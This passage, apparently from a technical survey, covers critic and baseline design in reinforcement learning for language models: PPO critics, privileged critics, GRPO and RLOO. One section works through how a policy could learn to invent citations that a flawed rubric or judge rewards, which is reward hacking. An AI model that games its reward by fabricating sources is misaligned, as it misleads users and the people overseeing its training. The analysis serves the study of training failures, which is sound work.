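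None of these results clearly contradicts the flat curve. Shen and colleagues trained their two critics on different data, and some sets of responses have outcomes that are easier to predict. Liu and colleagues measured the policy's accuracy instead of the critic's error, and left testing a wider range of seeds to future work. If their results vary across seeds as much as those in *Bringing Value Models Back*, the rising trend over four sizes could be partly luck. The controlled test is better evidence about ordinary critics between 0.6B and 14B, but it covers only one frozen policy and one kind of task.

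### What can a complexity argument show?

*Bringing Value Models Back* explains its flat curve with computational complexity. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of simple gates limited in the same way. An ordinary critic predicts in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and earlier theoretical work places such networks in TC⁰ when their numerical precision is limited.

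Other theoretical work constructed decision problems whose value functions are as hard to compute as anything in P. If TC⁰ is strictly smaller than P, as most computer scientists believe, there are some value functions that a one-pass critic cannot compute, however many parameters it has. For example, if a policy has written a long program and the reward depends on the program's output, predicting the reward exactly may require working through the program step by step. A critic that writes out intermediate steps can do this in principle, because every token it writes adds another pass through the network.

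This worst-case argument shows that a one-pass critic will fail on some prefixes once they are long enough, but not how often such prefixes occur in ordinary text or how large the average error will be. A critic could fail on all of them and still be accurate nearly everywhere else. The argument also concerns inputs that grow without limit, whereas the responses in these experiments had at most 8,192 tokens. For any fixed length, a sufficiently large network can represent every value function, so the theory doesn't predict a flat curve between 0.6B and 14B.

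The large differences between seeds count against the explanation that the main obstacle is what the network can represent, because every seed of a given size should then run into the same limit. The differences suggest that training often settles on poor solutions. Li and colleagues' account, in which the loss on each response favours predictions that stay flat, would also explain why extra parameters help so little, since the loss favours flat predictions equally at every size.

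### A critic that reasons in words

*Bringing Value Models Back* proposes an alternative, GenAC, that keeps the language model's original last layer. The method splits a response into segments of about 120 tokens. After each segment, the critic receives the problem and the partial solution, writes a short analysis, and gives a score from 0 to 10, which the method divides by 10.

A value depends on the policy, so the prompt also describes the policy. It includes the policy's size and a running average of its recent success rate, along with an instruction to infer the policy's abilities from the partial solution. An ordinary critic has to store this information in its weights.

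Training has three stages. The critic first imitates analyses written by GPT-5, mainly to learn the format and keep the reasoning short. It then trains by reinforcement learning on responses from the frozen policy. For a prediction $\hat v$ and an observed reward $R$, the critic's own reward is $1-(R-\hat v)^2$. If the true chance of success is $V$, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(R-\hat v)^2\big]=1-V(1-V)-(\hat v-V)^2$$

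which is highest when the prediction equals the true value. In the last stage, the policy and the critic train together.

GenAC's critics made smaller errors at every size, improved as they grew, and varied much less between seeds. The gap was wider on problems unlike the training data:

| Test | Ordinary critic | GenAC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, training distribution | 0.067 | 0.053 |
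| Mean squared error, AIME 2024 | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| Mean squared error, graduate-level science questions | 0.058 | 0.030 |
| Picks the best of 2 next segments (chance: 50%) | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| Picks the best of 8 next segments (chance: 12.5%) | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Reasoning was not enough without training on this policy's outcomes. GPT-5, which had no such training, had an error of 0.129 with the description of the policy and 0.164 without it, at least about twice the error of an ordinary trained critic. For the fully trained critic, the description lowered the error from 0.058 to 0.051. The test used a frozen policy, so it doesn't show whether the description helps the critic keep up with a changing policy, which is the description's main purpose.

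The policy improved less than the critic did. In its one reported run, the GenAC policy averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks. Three runs with an ordinary pretrained critic averaged 50.9% and ranged from 50.4% to 51.2%. GenAC's lead comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two small exam sets, and it was slightly behind on the other four benchmarks combined. GenAC also needs about 2.1 times as much computation per round as PPO, because its critic writes roughly 300 tokens for every 120 tokens of response.

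The gain may be modest partly because these runs used λ = 1, where even an excellent critic mostly reduces noise. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) also uses a language model as the critic but sets λ to 0 on problems where the critic is judged ready. On those problems, it computes the advantage of a short stretch of text without finishing the response. This makes far more use of a good critic, but any systematic error in the critic's estimates directly affects the update.

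### Two small critics and their disagreement

Liu and colleagues instead reduced the compute the critic needs. Their method, AsyPPO, trains a large policy with two small critics and averages their predictions. Adding a second critic hardly helped on its own, because both started from the same pretrained model, saw the same data and made nearly identical predictions. AsyPPO therefore samples many responses to each prompt and gives half of them to each critic, so that both critics see every prompt but learn from different responses.

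In tests on math problems scored by a checker, with λ = 1, a single 1.7B critic could not reliably guide a 14B policy, but two could, and adding more helped little. The full method beat PPO with a policy-sized critic by more than 6 points for a 4B policy and by about 3 points for 8B and 14B policies. It also cut peak memory by about 20%.

AsyPPO also uses the disagreement between its critics:

- Where the critics agree most, on 20% of positions, the method sets the advantage to zero. Liu and colleagues take agreement as a sign that the policy has little left to learn there.
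- Where the critics disagree most, also on 20% of positions, the method leaves out the entropy bonus, a term that rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. Many of these positions involve words with little bearing on the reasoning, so variety there is of little use.

The first rule changes what the policy learns, even at λ = 1. The mask depends only on the prefix, so a baseline still cancels at every remaining position. But the update no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward, because the mask removes a fifth of the positions. The critics can also agree about a prefix even when the next token matters. Suppose a policy is about to write a drug's dose and gets it right half the time. Both critics may correctly predict 0.5, and the mask would then remove the token that decides the outcome.

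Liu and colleagues found that positions with little disagreement usually had small gradients too, which suggests that this is uncommon. In a test that trained on each batch four times, which makes overfitting more likely, masking raised accuracy by about 6 points. The two critics can also make the same mistake, because they start from the same pretrained model, and their agreement would hide it.

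### Building a stable recipe step by step

Qi and colleagues built their recipe, BPCO, by changing one thing at a time. They trained a 1.5B model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve, using a checker that scored each answer 0 or 1. A sound method should reach nearly full reward on such a small set, so a failure suggests a problem with the training method. They also measured accuracy on AIME 2025 to test the model on unseen problems.

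With λ = 1 and PPO's usual clipping, the reward rose and then collapsed. PPO limits the ratio of new to old probability, so a 20% limit lets a token with a probability of 0.001 rise only to 0.0012, while one with a probability of 0.8 can fall to 0.64. Qi and colleagues switched to DPPO, which limits the absolute change in probability to the same amount for every token. Training became stable with the same kind of critic, so the critic alone did not cause the collapse. When they then lowered λ to 0.99, training became unstable again, and they kept that setting as a stress test for the next steps.

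**Bounded predictions.** With a reward of 0 or 1, the true value always lies between 0 and 1, but the ordinary value head can output any number, and here it went well outside that range. Qi and colleagues passed the head's output $z$ through an arctangent:

$$V_\phi(s_t)=R_{\min}+(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\Big(\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan z\Big)$$

Here $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards. When λ is below 1, a prediction of 3 acts like a bonus larger than any real reward, and the bound prevents this. The training reward then approached 1. The bound would need some adaptation for preference fine-tuning, because a reward model's scores have no fixed range and the KL penalty adds another unbounded term.

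**The training target.** Up to this point, the critic's target also used λ = 0.99, so for most tokens in a long response the target consisted largely of the critic's own earlier predictions. Explained variance against this target quickly approached 1, but the policy's training remained unstable.

A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose the critic predicts 0.9 throughout a long response that fails and 0.2 throughout one that succeeds. A thousand tokens before the end, the final reward has a weight of $0.99^{1000}$ in the target, or 0.00004, so the targets there are almost exactly 0.9 and 0.2. If the critic repeats its old predictions, it explains nearly all the variation in the target, even though it scores the failed response higher than the successful one. Its explained variance against the actual rewards of 0 and 1 is about −1.9.

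Qi and colleagues then trained the critic on the observed reward, as Yuan and colleagues had done, and kept λ = 0.99 for the policy. Training became faster and steadier, and explained variance fell to a believable level.

**Raw advantages.** Next they stopped normalizing advantages by batch. At λ = 1, a correct critic's advantages average zero, so normalization turns positive advantages negative only if the critic is wrong on average. For example, if 95% of responses succeed and the critic predicts 0.8 for most prefixes, the mean advantage is about +0.15, and subtracting it makes any smaller positive advantage negative. Without normalization, training reward was about the same, but accuracy on AIME 2025 held up better.

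Giving the critic the reference answer was a separate, optional step. The last change was the length-dependent λ from *VAPO*, $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha L)$ for a response of $L$ tokens, with α = 0.4 where *VAPO* used 0.05. The larger α raises the weight of the final reward in the first token's advantage from two billionths to about 8%. With a fixed λ of 0.99, the model fitted the training problems fastest, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked and then fell. With λ = 1, it learned more slowly but showed no such decline. With the length-dependent λ, it learned faster than with λ = 1 and lost less accuracy than with the fixed 0.99.

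Each step kept the earlier changes, so the sequence doesn't show what every choice does by itself. For instance, the test of the bound also used λ = 0.99 and a target built from the critic's predictions. Later ablations on 40,300 problems better indicate which choices matter. Removing the bound slowed learning and lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, while restoring normalization did only modest harm.

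Qi and colleagues also compared BPCO with a critic-based method that differed only in having an unbounded head and normalized advantages. BPCO did better on mathematics with 30B models. It learned faster on open-ended prompts, where a language model scored the responses against a written rubric. The open-ended experiment is the closest to preference fine-tuning, though the language model judge was not trained on human comparisons for the task.

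### Predicting a distribution

*Start Classifying* (2026) also changes the critic's output. Its critic divides the range of possible values into 101 bins and assigns each a probability. The training target spreads probability around the observed reward in a narrow bell curve. PPO receives only the mean of the predicted distribution, so the policy update keeps the same form.

On mathematics problems graded by a checker, with λ = 1, this raised a 7B model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 15.9% to 18.7%. It also raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 38.5% to 48.1%. Two bins gave an average accuracy of 15.5%, and 101 bins without the smoothing gave 14.9%, so the smoothing seems to matter more than the number of outputs.

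The paper attributes the gain to better calibration, and its critic's predictions did match the success rates of sampled continuations more closely. The paper also points to more balanced advantages. On AIME 2024, the average advantage was −0.60 for failures and +0.23 for successes with the ordinary critic, and about −0.46 and +0.46 with the new one.

However, a correct critic's advantages average zero, so successes and failures should have advantages of equal size only if half the responses succeed. If a third succeed, a typical success's advantage should be about twice as large as a typical failure's. The ordinary critic's figures would be right if about 72% of the responses had succeeded, and the new critic's figures would be right if half had. The policy trained with the ordinary critic solved 34% of its attempts at AIME 2024, although the comparison left out problems where every response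 was right or every response was wrong. Both critics probably overestimated the chance of success, the ordinary one by much more.

In the bandit experiments, an overestimated baseline helped the policy keep trying alternatives. That result may not carry over to PPO on language models, because the ordinary critic's overestimates did not keep the policy's answers varied, at least when measured over 256 attempts.

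### Which choices change what the policy learns?

If a choice only reduces noise, larger batches should make it matter less. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, split the average squared error of an update into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\hat g_B-g\rVert^2\big]=\lVert b\rVert^2+\frac{V}{B}$$

Here $g$ is the true policy gradient, $\hat g_B$ its estimate from a batch of $B$ responses, $b$ the bias and $V$ the variance from a single response. Doubling the batch halves the second part and leaves the first alone. By this standard, most of the critic's design affects only the speed of learning at λ = 1 but can affect what the policy learns at lower settings:

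| Choice | λ = 1 | λ below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Size, reasoning in words, averaging two critics | Noise | Noise and bias |
| Bounded or binned output | Noise | Noise and bias |
| Training target for a separate critic | Noise | Noise and bias |
| Critic's loss updates weights shared with the policy | Changes the policy directly | Changes the policy directly |
| Zeroing advantages where critics agree | Bias | Bias |
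| Dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation | Reweights batches | Reweights batches and enlarges existing bias |

The λ used for the policy determines which column applies. Adapting λ to response length still leaves some bias, because even at α = 0.4 the critic's predictions make up about 92% of the weight in the first token's advantage.

Wei and colleagues' experiments fit this division. They trained a 3B model on mathematics problems, with a checker grading its answers and critics that also saw the reference answer and a solution. PPO that relied heavily on its critic (α = 0.1) fell behind GRPO once batches reached about 1,000 responses. With α at 0.5 or 1.5, PPO matched GRPO at the largest batches. This may help explain how *VAPO* succeeded while relying on its critic even more. It used only 512 responses per update, and at that size the reduction in noise may still outweigh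 the added bias.

The entries marked "Noise" also depend on the other conditions of the baseline proof, and PPO's clipping breaks one of them. Because training stops after a limited number of updates, a critic that only speeds up learning can still change the final policy.

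## What information should the critic be given?

A deployed language model has only the prompt to work from, but the critic is needed only during training, so developers can give it information the policy never sees, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem or the rubric a judge will use to score the response. This is called a privileged critic. The idea predates its use in language models. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) mentions a StarCraft II agent whose baseline received the opponent's private observations during training.

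### When extra information is harmless

If the critic serves only as a baseline (λ = 1), giving it extra information leaves the average update unchanged as long as that information is independent of the token being judged, given the prefix. The policy then picks each token with the same probability whatever the information is, so the baseline proof still applies if its other conditions hold. A reference answer and a description of the policy, like the one in GenAC's prompt, meet the independence condition because they exist before the policy writes anything. Other responses to the same prompt and their rewards also meet it because the policy samples each response separately.

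The critic can also be given information that arrives after an action, as long as the action didn't affect it. In an example from Mesnard and colleagues, Alice plays soccer with strangers and makes mistakes, but her partner Megan turns out to be excellent and wins the game for them. An ordinary baseline predicts an even chance of winning, so Alice's mistakes get credit for the victory. A baseline that includes Megan's skill, which Alice's actions didn't affect, would have predicted the win, and the advantage assigned to Alice's mistakes falls to nearly zero. For a language model that uses tools, whether a search engine happened to be down would be similar information.

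### What happens when the critic sees too much

If the critic is given the reward that the response received, it predicts that reward perfectly. Every advantage is then $R-R=0$, so the policy learns nothing, even though the critic's explained variance is 1, its maximum.

Seeing the chosen token does similar damage less visibly. Suppose the policy picks between two tokens with equal probability, and the response succeeds 80% of the time after one and 20% of the time after the other. An ordinary critic predicts 0.5 before the choice, which gives expected advantages of +0.3 and −0.3. A critic that sees the token predicts 0.8 or 0.2, and both expected advantages become zero. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, give the term that training must add to make such a baseline valid:

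$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(s_t,a)\big]$$

If the baseline is the token's exact value, this term carries the entire learning signal, so leaving it out removes the signal.

A small programming error could make the policy learn less as the critic gets better. In a language model, the value after a token is the same as the value of choosing that token. If a program matched each token with the critic's prediction from one position too late, an accurate critic would therefore cancel the expected advantage of every token except the last.

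Bias of this kind doesn't always lower scores. Tucker and colleagues read the code for several earlier methods with action-dependent baselines. They found that it departed from the unbiased formulas in the papers, and that these departures explained the reported gains on simulated control tasks with programmed rewards.

The critic's weights can also leak the reward. If the critic trains on a response before predicting its value, its prediction may simply reproduce the memorized reward. *Le Critique* avoids this by computing a response's advantages before adding the response to the critic's training data.

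### Answers, solved puzzles and other responses

*Le Critique*, from the AI company Mistral, compared a privileged critic with an ordinary one and with the mean reward of a group of responses. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, λ was 1 throughout, and a checker gave each response a reward of 0 or 1.

| Task | Extra input | Responses per prompt | Seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
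| Reasoning Gym (generated puzzles) | Correct answer | 1 | 2 | Ordinary critic levelled off earlier; no group mean possible |
| Reasoning Gym | Correct answer | 8 | 2 | Small gain over the ordinary critic; both beat the group mean |
| CodeIO (predicting a program's input or output) | The other three responses and their rewards | 4 | 3 | Ordinary critic slightly below the group mean; privileged critic above both |
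| Sudoku, one cell per turn | Completed grid | 4 | 3 | Largest gain; ordinary critic below the group mean |

The paper points out that giving the critic more information can't make the best possible prediction worse. In these tasks it doesn't make it better either, because the prompt already determines the correct answer and the completed grid, and the other responses don't affect how this one will turn out. A perfect critic would therefore make the same predictions without the extra input, so the gains must come from making the values easier for a real network to learn. For example, a critic given the solution can judge a half-filled Sudoku grid by comparing the two, while an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle itself.

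In *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Baisero and Amato (2021) suggest a similar reading for agents that can't see their whole environment. They argue that the policy gradient needs only the value given what the agent has seen, and conjecture that the hidden state helps because it conveniently summarizes that history.

The privileged critic explained more of the variation in rewards in all four settings. The improvement was largest on Sudoku and smallest on Reasoning Gym with eight responses, where the reward gain was also smallest. But higher explained variance doesn't by itself show that the critic got better at telling good steps from bad ones.

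The comparison with the ordinary critic is fair, since both used the same hardware and training settings. The group-mean runs had the same number of responses but used two fewer eight-GPU machines. All the results are rewards on the training tasks, so they don't show how well the policies did on new problems.

Self-distillation uses hidden information differently. A copy of the model is given the answer or feedback on the finished response, and the policy is trained to imitate that copy's token probabilities. *Le Critique* notes that this changes the policy's training objective and may train the policy to imitate reasoning it can't reproduce without the answer. But self-distillation can use feedback on the finished response, which a baseline must not be given.

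### Faster learning and earlier overfitting

Qi and colleagues trained a model on a small set of mathematics problems, with a checker as the reward. Showing the critic the reference answer made the training reward rise faster and more steadily. Accuracy on unseen problems from AIME 2025 also rose faster, but it peaked and began to fall sooner than when the critic did not see the answer.

The policy probably overfit sooner because it learned more efficiently from a small set of problems, not because the critic's feedback was worse. The larger experiment fits this explanation. On about 40,300 problems, giving the critic the reference answer sped up training and improved AIME 2025 accuracy. Official solutions helped modestly, although only about 7,300 of the problems had them.

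In the paper's experiment with open-ended prompts and a language model as judge, showing the critic the judge's rubric raised the critic's explained variance but not the policy's reward. Qi and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple for the rubric to help. Alternatively, most of the remaining noise may have come from sources that a better baseline can't remove, such as the limited number of responses in each batch.

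### Reading the policy's own internal states

Useful information can also come from inside the policy. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, replaced the critic with a linear regression on numbers that the policy computes anyway. Their method, POISE, uses:

- the average hidden state over the last few tokens of the prompt, taken from one middle layer;
- the same average over the last few tokens of the reasoning;
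- three measures of how uncertain the policy was about its next token, averaged over the whole response, the reasoning and the answer.

For Qwen3-4B, the regression uses 5,123 numbers to predict the policy's chance of success on the prompt. It makes one prediction for the whole response, so it can't assign credit to individual tokens.

The update already computes these hidden states, so POISE only adds the work of refitting a small regression, whereas a critic the size of the policy roughly doubles memory use and the compute needed for optimization. However, POISE needs two responses to every prompt, which halves the number of different prompts in a batch of fixed size.

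It needs two because a response's own hidden states depend on the tokens in it. Using them for that response's baseline would violate the independence condition, so POISE computes each response's baseline from the other response. Choi and colleagues tested what happens otherwise, on mathematics problems with a checker:

| Source of the baseline | Responses per prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
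| Prompt's hidden states only | 1 | 47.5% |
| Prompt and the same response | 1 | 40.7% |
| Prompt and the other response | 2 | 50.1% |

Adding information about the response being judged lowered accuracy by nearly 7 points. The formula suggests that the bias favours responses that looked more likely to fail. Suppose two responses both earn a reward of 1, and the regression predicts 0.9 from the hidden states of the first and 0.5 from those of the second. Their advantages are 0.1 and 0.5, so training favours the second. With a preference reward, the same mistake might teach a model to sound hesitant, or to adopt any other trait that lowers the prediction, even though the trait doesn't affect the reward.

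Choi and colleagues compared the accuracy of the regression with that of separately trained critics on 20 combinations of policy and dataset, covering mathematics, coding, tool use and instructions that a program can check. The regression had a lower average error in 16 combinations and a higher correlation with measured success rates in 18. On competition mathematics with Qwen3-4B, its average error was 0.141, compared with 0.262 for the critic.

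These critics were weak baselines for the regression because they received only the prompt, while the regression also received a response, and because they were trained on just 4,096 examples. On one coding dataset, the critic's predictions had a correlation of 0.056 with the true success rates, so it had learned almost nothing.

Full training runs give a better comparison. On mathematics, POISE scored 50.1%, while PPO with a policy-sized critic that made a prediction at every token scored 49.3%. Across 17 benchmarks from several fields, POISE scored 58.1 to PPO's 57.2 with one policy and 49.9 to 49.3 with another. Chance could explain gaps this small. Still, an estimate of prompt difficulty that takes little compute did about as well as a full critic, as one would expect if critics mostly learn difficulty and can hardly rank the steps. Choi and colleagues leave open whether the method would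 work with noisier, graded scores from rubrics or judges.

### When a privileged critic bootstraps

When λ is below 1, the advantage also includes the critic's predictions for later prefixes, so independence from the current token no longer guarantees an unbiased update. Leaving information out of the critic's input can bias the update as well.

Baisero and Amato analysed a common design in robotics, in which the critic receives the true state of the environment instead of the agent's history of observations. They proved that this critic's values are generally biased and often not well defined. In one of their test tasks, the agent comes to a fork with heaven on one side and hell on the other, and can find out which is which by first visiting a priest. The visit changes only the agent's information, so a critic that receives only the positions of the agent and heaven must give the same value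 to an agent at the fork whether or not it has visited the priest. A bootstrapped update therefore treats the detour as wasted time.

A language model that edits code could run into the same problem. Reading the documentation leaves the files unchanged, so a critic given the files but not the transcript would assign the same value before and after the model reads it. With λ below 1, training might teach the model to start editing straight away.

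The remedy is to give the critic both the history $h$ and the hidden state $u$. Baisero and Amato proved that these values are correct on average:

$$V^\pi(h)=\mathbb{E}_{u\mid h}\big[V^\pi(h,u)\big]$$

They tested this on eight navigation tasks with programmed rewards, running every configuration 20 times with critics that bootstrapped one step ahead. The state-only critic was competitive on one task and did poorly or became unstable on the others. The critic given both state and history matched or beat the state-only and history-only critics on every task, and only it solved the two hardest versions of the heaven-and-hell problem. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also recommends using both inputs by default for teams of agents.

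*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to any signal that depends on the hidden state, so the critic needn't be given the whole state. But the proof concerns exact values, and the extra input won't necessarily make them easier for a trained critic to learn.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) identifies one case where giving the critic extra information should help. For linear critics, access to the hidden state removes errors that arise when the agent's memory treats different situations as the same. A language model that reads its entire prefix has less of this problem, but the problem could return in long tasks where the system drops or summarizes older text.

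Privileged critics for language models normally receive both the prefix and the answer, which is the combination recommended on theoretical grounds. They still make ordinary errors, and the extra input may bias those errors. A critic given an official solution might learn to score other solutions by their similarity to it, and would then underrate a valid solution that takes another route. This only adds noise at λ = 1, but at a lower λ, training would discourage the alternative route even though the checker accepts it.

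A little bootstrapping can still raise rewards. *Le Critique* lowered λ from 1 to about 0.9999 on Reasoning Gym, and rewards averaged over two seeds rose for both the ordinary and the privileged critic. For the longest responses, this λ gives the final reward about 40% of the weight in the first token's advantage.

### What would a critic do with a flawed rubric?

When training samples more than one response to a prompt, developers can show the critic the other responses and their scores. If a language model judges responses against a rubric, developers can also show the critic that rubric, with whatever flaws it has. A learned preference model has no written rubric, and preference fine-tuning usually has no correct answer to show the critic.

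If a rubric awards points for citations without checking that the sources exist, giving the critic that rubric would probably help the policy learn to invent citations in fewer updates. Suppose responses score 0.9 with citations and 0.5 without, and the policy cites something in 10% of its responses, so the expected score before it chooses whether to cite is 0.54. A critic given the rubric would raise its prediction to 0.9 as soon as a citation appears, so the citation gets an advantage of +0.36 and the tokens after it get about zero. A critic that hasn't learned the pattern keeps predicting 0.54, so every later token in the response also gets +0.36. That extra credit cancels over many samples, but it adds noise, which can slow learning.

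This is an inference that neither *Le Critique* nor Qi and colleagues tested. The closest evidence comes from the small mathematics dataset, where a better-informed critic made both the early gains and the later decline come sooner. In that experiment, though, the checker was sound and the decline came from overfitting. The rubric experiment measured only the judge's score, which would rise whether the policy was improving or exploiting the judge.

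Showing the critic the rubric could slow exploitation if the rubric is sound but the judge applies it badly. Suppose the rubric requires accurate citations and the judge can't distinguish real ones from fakes. A critic that can recognize a fake may at first lower its predicted score when one appears. At a low λ, that drop counts against the fake citation even though the judge will reward it. The protection would be temporary, because the critic trains on the judge's scores and would learn to stop lowering its prediction for fakes.

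At λ = 1 there is no such protection even at the start, because the average update is the same whatever information the critic is given. Giving the critic information about which citations are fake would not stop the policy from learning to write them, so that information has to go into the reward.

A direct test would be to train two policies against the same flawed rubric, each with its own critic, and show the rubric to only one critic. People could then rate responses from both policies at points where their rubric scores were equal. Comparing the policies after equal numbers of updates would mostly show which had learned faster.

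## What do GRPO and leave-one-out methods use instead of a critic, and how do they err?

Instead of a critic's prediction, GRPO and RLOO use the rewards $R_1,\dots,R_K$ of $K$ responses to the same prompt. The average reward is a rough estimate of the prompt's value. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to do without PPO's value network. One drawback, as *Le Critique* points out, is that a group can't be used until its slowest response is finished.

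### Three formulas and one group of rewards

RLOO compares each response with the average of the others:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

This baseline is independent of the tokens in response $i$, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. Its expected value is $V^\pi(x)$, the value of the prompt $x$ before the policy has written anything.

Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, $\bar R$, and GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation:

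$$A_i^{\mathrm{Dr.\,GRPO}}=R_i-\bar R,\qquad A_i^{\mathrm{GRPO}}=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R},\qquad \sigma_R=\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_j(R_j-\bar R)^2}$$

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Method | Advantage of the success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1/3 = −0.33 |
| Dr. GRPO (mean-centring) | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
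| GRPO | 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 | −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 |

The first two rows differ only by a factor of 3/4. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a short proof for any group. Write $b_i$ for the RLOO baseline. The rewards add up to $R_i+(K-1)b_i$, so

$$R_i-\bar R=R_i-\frac{R_i+(K-1)b_i}{K}=\frac{K-1}{K}\,(R_i-b_i)$$

The group mean includes the response's own reward, which breaks the independence condition, but this only shrinks every advantage by the same factor. If all groups are the same size, a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. A higher learning rate can't make up for GRPO's division by $\sigma_R$, because $\sigma_R$ varies from group to group.

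### Every token gets the same credit

All three methods give every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose solving a problem starts with setting up an equation. The policy gets the setup right half the time. It reaches the answer from half of its correct setups and from none of its wrong ones, so it succeeds on 25% of its attempts. A typical group of four responses then has two with correct setups, one of which fails later. RLOO gives the correct setup in that failed response an advantage of −0.33, the same as it gives the two wrong setups.

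This averages out over many groups. The baseline is 0.25 on average, so a correct setup gets +0.75 half the time and −0.25 the other half, an average of +0.25. That is its true advantage, since the value rises from 0.25 to 0.5. In general, the expected RLOO advantage of a token is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}}\mid s_t,a_t\big]=A^\pi(s_t,a_t)+V^\pi(s_t)-V^\pi(x)$$

and the last two terms depend only on the prefix, so they cancel in the average update. RLOO behaves like PPO at λ = 1 with a critic whose prediction never changes during a response. It also needs the same conditions, including fresh samples and equal weights for all tokens.

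GRPO and leave-one-out methods produce noisier advantage estimates than an accurate critic would. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time but has just made a mistake that lowers its chance to 2%. With a perfect critic, the mean squared advantage at that point would be 0.02. With a baseline of 0.5 it is 0.25, about 13 times as much, and in a group of eight the baseline's own sampling error adds another 0.04. Trained critics achieve little of this possible reduction, because their predictions barely change within a response. VinePPO assigns different credit to different parts of a response without a critic, but it has to generate extra continuations.

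Some of the noise cancels within a group because the group's advantages sum to zero. If all the responses open with the same words, for example, their contributions to the gradient on those words cancel exactly. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) derives a more general result, that any part of the gradient shared by successes and failures cancels. The paper offers this as a reason why training leaves a model's representations of coherent text largely intact, but adds that shared activations don't guarantee identical gradients.

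### What dividing by the standard deviation does

If $k$ of $K$ responses succeed and the reward is 0 or 1, GRPO gives each success an advantage of $\sqrt{(K-k)/k}$ and each failure $-\sqrt{k/(K-k)}$. For groups of sixteen:

| Successes | Success, mean-centred | Failure, mean-centred | Success, GRPO | Failure, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | −0.06 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
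| 8 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.06 | −0.94 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

The advantage of 3.87 looks alarming, but only one response gets it. Bay and Yearick work out the update for the whole group. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average direction that makes the successful responses more likely, and $\bar s_-$ the same for the failed ones. Then

$$g_{\mathrm{GRPO}}=\sigma_R\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad g_{\mathrm{Dr.\,GRPO}}=\sigma_R^2\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

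With one success in sixteen, $\sigma_R$ is 0.24, and with eight it is 0.5. For the same difference in direction, the update from the group with one success is 23% as large as the update from the evenly split group without dividing by $\sigma_R$, and 48% as large with it. GRPO therefore still gives the largest updates to evenly split groups, but it roughly doubles the relative weight of groups this lopsided.

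With very large groups, GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on a prompt, while Dr. GRPO maximizes the average of $p$ itself. GRPO therefore gives a small gain in success rate 2.3 times as much weight at 5% or 95% as at 50%. Small groups weaken this effect for hard prompts, because most groups sampled from those prompts contain no success. With eight responses per group ($K=8$), Bay and Yearick's formula implies that a small gain at 5% counts about 1.3 times as much as one at 50%.

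It is less clear whether this reweighting is harmful. Liu, Chen and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), call it a difficulty bias and remove it. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) mainly criticizes the weight on easy prompts, because it concentrates the update on problems the policy already solves. But the weighting is symmetric, so hard prompts also get more weight. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 prompts and right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO improved performance on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the division shrinks the advantages nearly threefold when one response in eight succeeds, so comparisons of the two methods may need a different learning rate for each.

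When a fixed rule gives each response a reward of 0 or 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, but the average update on any one prompt still raises its success rate. The division is less safe with the graded scores that reward models give, because the squared GRPO advantages in a group add up to $K$ however far apart the scores are. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a difference that may be only reward-model error moves the policy as much as a real one.

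Dividing by $\sigma_R$ can reverse a preference. With two responses per prompt, GRPO gives +1 to the higher score and −1 to the lower, whatever the margin. Suppose one style of answer always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.5 four times in five and 1.5 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 0.7, but the first wins 80% of the comparisons, so GRPO favours the first. Such reversals fade in larger groups, where no single response affects $\sigma_R$ much.

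### Overconfidence about uncertain outcomes

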